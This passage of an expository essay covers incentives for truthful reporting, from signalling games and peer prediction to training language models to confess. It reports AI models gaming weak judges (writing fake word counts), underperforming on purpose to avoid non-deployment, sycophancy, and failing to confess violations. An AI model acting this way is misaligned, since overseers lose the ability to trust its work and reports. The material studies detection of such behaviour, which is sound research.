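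Pęski and Stewart point out a practical benefit of safe questions. Danz and colleagues found that people reported more truthfully when researchers told them only that honesty was best. A researcher can truthfully tell people to make their best choice and then report honestly only if the question is safe. Pęski and Stewart's results are theoretical, so they do not show how often people spot an opportunity to fail on purpose. The results also depend on the researcher knowing how the person values each outcome, which is reasonable in a laboratory but less so elsewhere.

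### Language models that confess

Language models also act and then report. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to get a high score without doing what the user asked. If one reward covers both the answer and the model's account of it, an honest account can lower that reward, so training may teach the model to hide what it did.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a way to reward a model for reporting honestly on its answer, separately from the reward for the answer itself. After the model answers, a further message asks for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model, the judge, scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, and nothing in the confession can lower that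 reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to a tip line that pays wrongdoers to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

Separating the rewards reduces g to 0 in the basic inequality. The judge can still make mistakes, as the second test in the home exam can, but honesty is better at any K above 0 if the judge accepts honest admissions more often than false denials.

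Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task in which a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of passing them by cheating, so cheating earns a higher expected reward for the answer. But even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing earns more than denying as long as the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time. They expect this to be common, because a model that cheated can easily show how, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible one.

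This argument is weakest when cheating is hard to detect. A false claim that nothing is wrong may be as hard to check as the answer itself. If the judge accepts 95% of false denials and 90% of honest admissions, training favours denial, and a larger K makes this worse.

### What the confessions revealed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

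In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting wrong counts in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the idea that a judge can reward honest confessions even when it cannot judge the original work, at least when the fault is easy to demonstrate.

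Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model already rarely accused itself falsely. When it had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to say that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. A model that says it is unsure is not necessarily lying, so some of this improvement may reflect more thorough reports rather than greater honesty.

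Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues considered most of these cases borderline.

They also gave confessions to a monitor, a program that looks for signs of particular behaviour. In many cases, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working out an answer, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which is not the kind of wrongdoing that confessions are meant to report. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the instructions a confession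 covers and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Separate rewards also protect against the problem with the multiple-choice question. If the reward for a good confession also counted towards the answer, the model could learn to fail in ways that are easy to confess. But the same network produces both outputs, so training one may still change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could therefore, in theory, make the model worse at its main task. It instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does the task, so training the adapter cannot affect the answers.

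## Agents who learn by changing one thing at a time

A designer can stop a model's reports from interfering with its answers by training the two separately, but each part then improves separately. If honest reports earn more reward only once the other part responds to them differently, training may not change either part, even when honesty would earn both more reward.

### When Rosa's brother does the planting

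Suppose Rosa still reports the soil type, but her brother Hugo now plants the field, and they share the farm's income. Hugo can't tell sand from clay, so he relies on a letter in which the agency recommends barley or rice. The soil is sandy, and the agency pays a reward K for a true report. For years Rosa has reported clay, the agency has recommended rice, and Hugo has planted barley because he has learned to do the opposite of what the agency recommends. This earns them 12.

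| | Hugo follows the letter | Hugo does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa reports sand (true) | 10 + K | 4 + K |
| Rosa reports clay (false) | 6 | 12 |

With K = 3, they would earn 13 if Rosa told the truth and Hugo followed the letter. But if only Rosa changes, the letter recommends barley, Hugo plants rice, and they earn 7. If only Hugo changes, he plants rice on sand and they earn 6. Whoever tries first will go back to the old routine. Changing the report alone pays only when

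4 + K > 12, or K > 8.

Once Rosa is honest, Hugo adds 6 to their income by following the letter, and they reach 10 + K.

If Rosa did both jobs, she could compare the two complete plans and would switch as soon as K exceeded 2. Two people are stuck in a Nash equilibrium until K exceeds 8, and so are two separately trained parts of a program with the same payoffs. The difference of 6 is what the farm loses when Hugo does the opposite of honest advice. If the wrong crop were worth 0 instead of 4, the difference would be 10 and K would have to exceed 12.

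The trap depends on Hugo keeping his response to Rosa's message fixed, because that response becomes wrong when the message changes its meaning. If he instead always planted barley, Rosa could start telling the truth and earn 10 + K at once.

Now suppose Hugo follows the letter some of the time, with probability y. Honesty then earns 4 + 6y + K on average and lying earns 12 − 6y, so honesty is better when

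y > (8 − K)/12.

With K = 3, Hugo must follow the letter more than 42% of the time before Rosa has a reason to be honest. With K = 6, 17% is enough. Hugo does better by following the letter only if more than half of Rosa's reports are true. K does not affect this threshold, because the reward depends on her report and not on what he plants.

A single program can also get stuck if it improves in small steps. Suppose it controls both the report and the planting, and tries honesty 10% of the time and obedience 10% of the time, independently of each other. When it tries either, it usually tries only one, so with K = 3 its average falls from 12 to 11.02. It would have to raise both to about 92% to do better than at the start. If it instead tried both together in 10% of the rounds, its average would rise to 12.1. A policy gradient that adjusts the two independently can therefore stop at a local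 optimum, which is one reason to doubt Ohsawa's general theorem about truthful self-play.

### Flags that nobody reads

Players can fall into a similar trap when they want the same thing and neither has a reason to lie. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in 1969. A lookout sees either a fire or a flood coming and raises a red or a blue flag. A villager sees only the flag and prepares for one of the two disasters. Both players earn 1 if the villager prepares for the right disaster and nothing otherwise. The flags have no meaning at first, so the players have to establish one.

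Suppose nine emergencies in ten are fires. A villager who ignores the flags and always prepares for fire is right 90% of the time. The lookout then has no reason to inform him, and if choosing the right flag takes any effort, she won't bother. As long as the flags carry no information, the villager has no reason to look at them. A blue flag is worth heeding only if it raises the probability of a flood from 10% to more than 50%. For that, the lookout must be more than nine times as likely to fly it before a flood as before a fire.

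If fires and floods are equally common, the trap is much weaker. Even a slight tendency to raise the blue flag before floods makes the flag worth heeding, and once the villager heeds it, the lookout gains by strengthening that tendency.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether simple learners would find a signalling system, in which the receiver always responds correctly. He used replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. According to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), he showed that signalling systems can emerge this way even if nobody deliberately gives the signals a meaning.

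Huttegger proved that this works for two equally likely states. In 2007, Huttegger and colleagues, and separately Pawlowitsch, found that it does not always work in larger games. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) notes that the starting points leading to inefficient signalling have positive measure, so a population starting at random has a nonzero chance of ending up there.

### How often learners fail

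Individuals who learn from their own successes have the same difficulty. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes this kind of learning with urns. The lookout has one urn for each emergency, containing a ball for each flag. The villager has one urn for each flag, containing a ball for each way to prepare. Each draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. If the villager prepares correctly, both add another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn, so successful choices become more likely.

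With two equally likely emergencies and two flags, the players almost certainly reach a signalling system. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021) gives failure rates from simulations of larger games.

| Number of states, signals and responses | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 8 | 59% |

*Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games* describes simulations of this kind by Barrett, with 1,000 runs of each game and a million rounds per run. A run counted as a failure if the players were succeeding less than 80% of the time at the end. Runs can also fail with only two states if one is more common than the other.

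In one example of failure, there are three equally common emergencies (fires, floods and storms) and three flags (red, blue and green). The lookout raises the red flag for both fires and floods, and chooses between blue and green at random for storms. When the villager sees red, he prepares for fire half the time and flood half the time. When he sees blue or green, he prepares for a storm. He is right two-thirds of the time.

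If the lookout alone starts using green for floods, the villager still prepares for a storm, and their success rate falls to one-half. If the villager alone starts reading green as a flood warning, their success rate also falls to one-half, because the lookout still uses green for half of all storms. They could reach 100% if the lookout used green only for floods and the villager read it as a flood warning.

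Hu and colleagues prove that the expected payoff rises on average from round to round and eventually settles. But they also prove that the players can settle on arrangements like this one with positive probability, so the improvement does not guarantee that they reach the best outcome.

The villagers can escape their trap in a way that Rosa and Hugo cannot. If the lookout happens to stop using green for storms, she loses nothing, because blue works just as well. The villager can then change his response to green without losing anything, and if he happens to read it as a flood warning, the lookout gains by using it for floods. Random changes make this kind of escape easier, and researchers have proposed mutation as a way out of inefficient signalling. However, players who keep changing at random never settle permanently.

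Other learning rules avoid the problem. Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that one rule, which builds each choice from a series of yes-or-no decisions, reaches an optimal signalling system in every game with as many signals as states, no matter how common each state is. The failure rates in the table therefore depend partly on how the players learn.

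### Language models that learn to hedge

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, trained language models at Google DeepMind to tell each other how reliable their answers were. An asker without a search tool puts a question to two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper can search or reply from memory, and labels its reply as an answer or a hedge. The asker then chooses a final answer. All three receive the same reward, which depends on the accuracy of that answer, minus a small penalty for each search.

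The asker and the helpers are copies of one model, Gemma 2 9B, so training changes senders and receivers together. For each question, the method generates 32 conversations, finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trains the model on the best conversation that used that sequence. The method therefore compares complete plans, as Rosa can when she does both jobs.

Even before training, when the asker received one answer and one hedge, it passed on the more confident reply 80% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that training can improve signals that receivers already use, but not whether training could make a model start using signals that it had ignored.

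Before training, the helpers ran searches on at least 96% of the questions. Afterwards, they ran searches on 10% to 48%, depending on the helper and the type of question. The Wikipedia helper's accuracy score on medical questions rose from 0.42 to 0.54 because it no longer relied on useless search results. But on one set of questions about obscure subjects, which it had not seen in training, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.43 because it searched too little.

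The model also became better at hedging when it was likely to be wrong. This improvement was much smaller when Eisenstein and colleagues told the asker which helper had sent each reply. The asker could then choose by source and rely less on the labels, so the helpers had less reason to use them carefully.

Helpers who share an interest in the right answer may still not reach the best arrangement. Suppose one helper is right 80% of the time when it searches, the other is right 70% of the time, and either is right 30% of the time when guessing. Each earns 1 if the asker gets the right answer, and searching costs a helper 0.1. If only the weaker helper searches, the stronger one earns 0.7 on average. If the stronger one starts searching too, the asker has two confident answers and picks one at random, so the stronger helper earns 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. If the weaker helper stops searching instead,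 both have to guess, and its earnings fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Neither gains by changing alone, although the group would be right more often if they swapped roles.

Eisenstein and colleagues prove that this second equilibrium disappears if the stronger helper's advantage is more than twice the cost of a search. It also disappears if the weaker helper's search improves its accuracy by less than the search costs. A designer can therefore avoid this equilibrium by giving the helpers tools that are good at different things.

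### Raters who learn from their earnings

Peer prediction is circular in the same way as the flags. Alice earns more by rating the plumber honestly than dishonestly only if other customers' ratings carry information. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, by Feng, Yu and Chen, studies whether raters who learn over many rounds become honest.

Suppose Alice and Tom rate a long series of similar jobs as "good" or "bad". Under a version of a rule called correlated agreement, each earns 1 for matching the other's rating of the current job and loses 1 for matching the other's rating of the previous job. Both see good work on 40% of jobs, both see bad work on 40%, and they see different things on the other 20%. If both are honest, their ratings match 80% of the time on the same job and 50% of the time on different jobs, so each earns an average of 0.3 per job. If either gives every job the same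 rating, both average 0.

A common measure of a learning method is regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round. A method has no regret if this loss, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero. Many standard learning methods have this property, but it does not make raters honest. If Alice and Tom both give ratings unrelated to what they saw, either one would earn 0 on average by switching to honesty alone, so neither regrets ignoring their own experience. Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment rule that uses a limited number of recent ratings, some pair of no-regret methods never leads to honesty.

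They then prove that honesty does emerge under correlated agreement if both raters use certain methods based on accumulated rewards. Such a rater keeps a running total of what each of four strategies would have earned: telling the truth, reporting the opposite, always saying "good" and always saying "bad". She tends to choose strategies with higher totals, and her probability of choosing one approaches 1 as its lead grows. Fixed versions of several well-known methods belong to this family.

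These raters escape the uninformative equilibrium because its strategies never build up a lead in total earnings. If Alice always says "good", she earns 1 whenever Tom says "good" and loses that 1 on the next job, so her total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for telling the truth and reporting the opposite always add up to zero, so when chance lowers one, it raises the other. If Alice favours honesty while Tom favours the opposite, both lose money and eventually change. If both favour honesty, or both favour the opposite, each one's choice raises the other's earnings from that strategy, and its lead keeps growing.

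The theorem does not separate honesty from consistent lying, because two raters who always report the opposite of what they saw earn exactly as much as two honest raters. To tell the two cases apart, the designer needs one more piece of information, such as whether good work is more common than bad.

The theorem published in 2022 also had a gap, which Sergey Alexeev pointed out. The corrected version adds the condition that the chance of choosing anything but the leading strategy must fall quickly as that strategy's lead grows. Without this condition, the probability that the raters choose the same informative strategy still approaches 1, but they may keep making occasional exceptions forever. The paper's simulations do not confirm the theorem, because they used probabilities that violate one of its assumptions and also counted pairs who settled on the same uninformative strategy.

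Nobody in this model has an outside gain. If Alice earned a little extra every time she said "bad", the total for always saying "bad" would grow steadily, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Models that judge each other's answers

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models without retraining them. One model answers a question, and three others judge whether the answer is right. A learning rule then adjusts each judge's probabilities according to how well its judgements match the others'.

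For each pair of judges, the method takes four questions and counts how often both said "right", how often both said "wrong", and how often they disagreed in each direction. It multiplies the first two counts and subtracts the product of the other two. If the judges agree that two answers are right and two are wrong, the result is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. If one judge always says "right", the result is 0. The method repeats this with four more questions and multiplies the two results to get the payment. Judges who agree on two right and two wrong answers in both batches earn 4 × 4 = 16.

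Chen and colleagues used judges with about 7 billion parameters each and ran the game for ten rounds. They compared the majority vote with the majority votes from four other methods.

| Test | Best of the other methods | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The first three tests show clear improvements. The last is less impressive, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would get 25% right. The weakest judge on ARC-Challenge improved from 57% to 86%, so some of the gain may come from weaker judges learning to copy stronger ones.

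Chen and colleagues prove that the judges converge to honesty, but they assume the judges start close to honesty and stay close to it. This assumption excludes the trap in which judges ignore the answers. If the other judges ignore the answers, a judge's expected payment is 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to start using them. A judge that always reports the opposite of what it believes also receives the same payment as an honest one, because both results change sign, which leaves their product unchanged.

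### Training on a model's predictability

Two papers from 2026 use peer prediction to change the models themselves. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* scores an answer by how much it helps a second model predict other models' answers. The second model can be very small; in the training experiment, it had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the models it scored.

In the experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. It regained most of the lost accuracy without seeing any correct answers. Peer prediction also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

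The scores came from a group of four models, only one of which had instructions to deceive. When two or three of the four were deceptive, a scorer with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. With a much smaller scorer, a deceptive model could on average still raise its score by switching to honesty, even if no other model switched and most of the others were deceptive. The paper suggests that a weak scorer relies more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

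The scores also track accuracy better in some subjects than in others. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics but −0.56 across general knowledge topics, so training on the scores could make a model less accurate in some areas.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) try to stop models from changing their answers to please a user. They use the Bayesian truth serum, the method that encouraged psychologists to admit to bad research practices. The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times. Each time, it also predicts how many people would answer "true", which serves as a prediction for the group.

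An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose every response predicts 60% "true" and the actual share is 80%. A "true" answer scores ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29, and a "false" answer scores ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ −0.69. Each response also gets a score for how accurate its prediction is. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

Mytsyk and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 800 questions, each with a user's opinion, and tested it on another 100. Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer to 23% of the questions. After training, it changed 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers had a similar effect. Another method that used correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1% and needed about one-eightieth as much computing.

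The method requires the answers and the predictions to improve together. Suppose the model predicts what an honest group would say, but many of its responses agree with the user. The user's answer is then more common than predicted, so the reward encourages it. The reward starts to favour honesty only once the predictions reflect how often the responses agree with the user. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise at first for this reason, and it did in four of the five runs that used some form of this reward. They ran each version only once, so this could be chance.

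They also tried each part of the reward alone, and several other rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers that change under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Score for the answer only | +24 | −29 |
| Score for the prediction only | −14 | +11 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 | −13 |
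| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |

When the reward did not depend on the predictions, nothing kept them accurate, and the model came to give the same answer to almost everything. Mytsyk and colleagues cannot explain why rewarding only the prediction worked so well, since that score does not depend on the answer.

In theory, the robust version has the stronger guarantee, because it makes honesty an equilibrium in any group of at least three, while the ordinary version requires a large group. Yet the robust version made the model more sycophantic, so making honesty an equilibrium was not enough for the model to learn it. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the rewards that worked did so because they are larger for rare answers.

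A group can also get stuck. If all 64 responses follow the user and confidently predict that the others will too, each scores 0. The training method, GRPO, updates the model only when scores differ within the group, so the model stays the same. A larger K would not help, because GRPO divides the scores by their spread, which cancels any multiplier. K would matter only if the model also received another reward.

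The result did not carry over well to other models. In similar tests with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the share of changed answers rose by one to three percentage points, which could be chance. The share fell by nine points with Phi-3, but only after Mytsyk and colleagues chose an earlier version of the model by hand, because later in training it gave the same answer every time.

### Four ways out

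Rosa and Hugo's farm allows a direct comparison of the remedies.

| Remedy | What it takes to leave the old routine |
|---|---|
| A larger reward for true reports | K above 8 |
| Changing the report and the response together | K above 2 |
| A farmhand who always follows the letter on a quarter of occasions | K above 5 |
| A reward for following the letter | More than 6 for Hugo, with no reward for true reports |

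The larger reward can be temporary. The agency could pay 9 for a true report until Hugo follows the letter more than 42% of the time, then reduce the reward to 3. Rosa would still have a reason to be honest, and Hugo to keep following the letter. The agency should not reduce K below 2, though, because Rosa and Hugo could then gain by agreeing to return to their old routine.

The easiest remedy is to change both habits together, which the siblings may manage by talking. Training programs on the best complete conversations, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, has a similar effect if some of those conversations happen to include both changes. But players who can coordinate on honesty can also coordinate on lying. The plumber's customers could do better by colluding, so the designer would not want to make collusion easier.

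Reliable players help in different ways depending on their role. If a farmhand who always follows the letter does a quarter of the planting, honesty is rewarded more often, so K only has to exceed 5. Honest reporters help less if Hugo treats every letter the same way, since he changes only when more than half of the reports are true. But if he can respond to each letter differently, a few honest reporters are enough. On sandy soil, the agency recommends barley only after a true report, so Hugo would learn to follow letters recommending barley even if they came only occasionally.

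The lookout example shows the same difference. Suppose nine emergencies in ten are fires, and some lookouts always raise the right flag. If the others choose flags at random, the villager should heed a blue flag only if more than 80% of the lookouts are reliable. If the others always raise the red flag, every blue flag comes from a reliable lookout, so the villager should heed it even if only a few lookouts are reliable. Similarly, Goel and colleagues' honest customers could break up a bad equilibrium because everyone else was giving the same answer.

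The agency can instead reward Hugo for following the letter. If it pays him more than 6 to do so, he will plant rice on sandy soil as long as Rosa lies. She can then raise the farm's income, not counting that payment, from 6 to 10 by telling the truth, even if she gets no reward for it. The agency has to see what Hugo plants, and it has to pay him despite bad harvests until Rosa starts telling the truth.

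This remedy also works only if the sender wants the receiver to succeed. Mia earned more when Noah guessed wrong, so paying him to believe her would only have made lying more profitable. When interests conflict, the messages must become worth believing before the receiver is paid to believe them, as the professor's letters did in Lin and colleagues' experiment.
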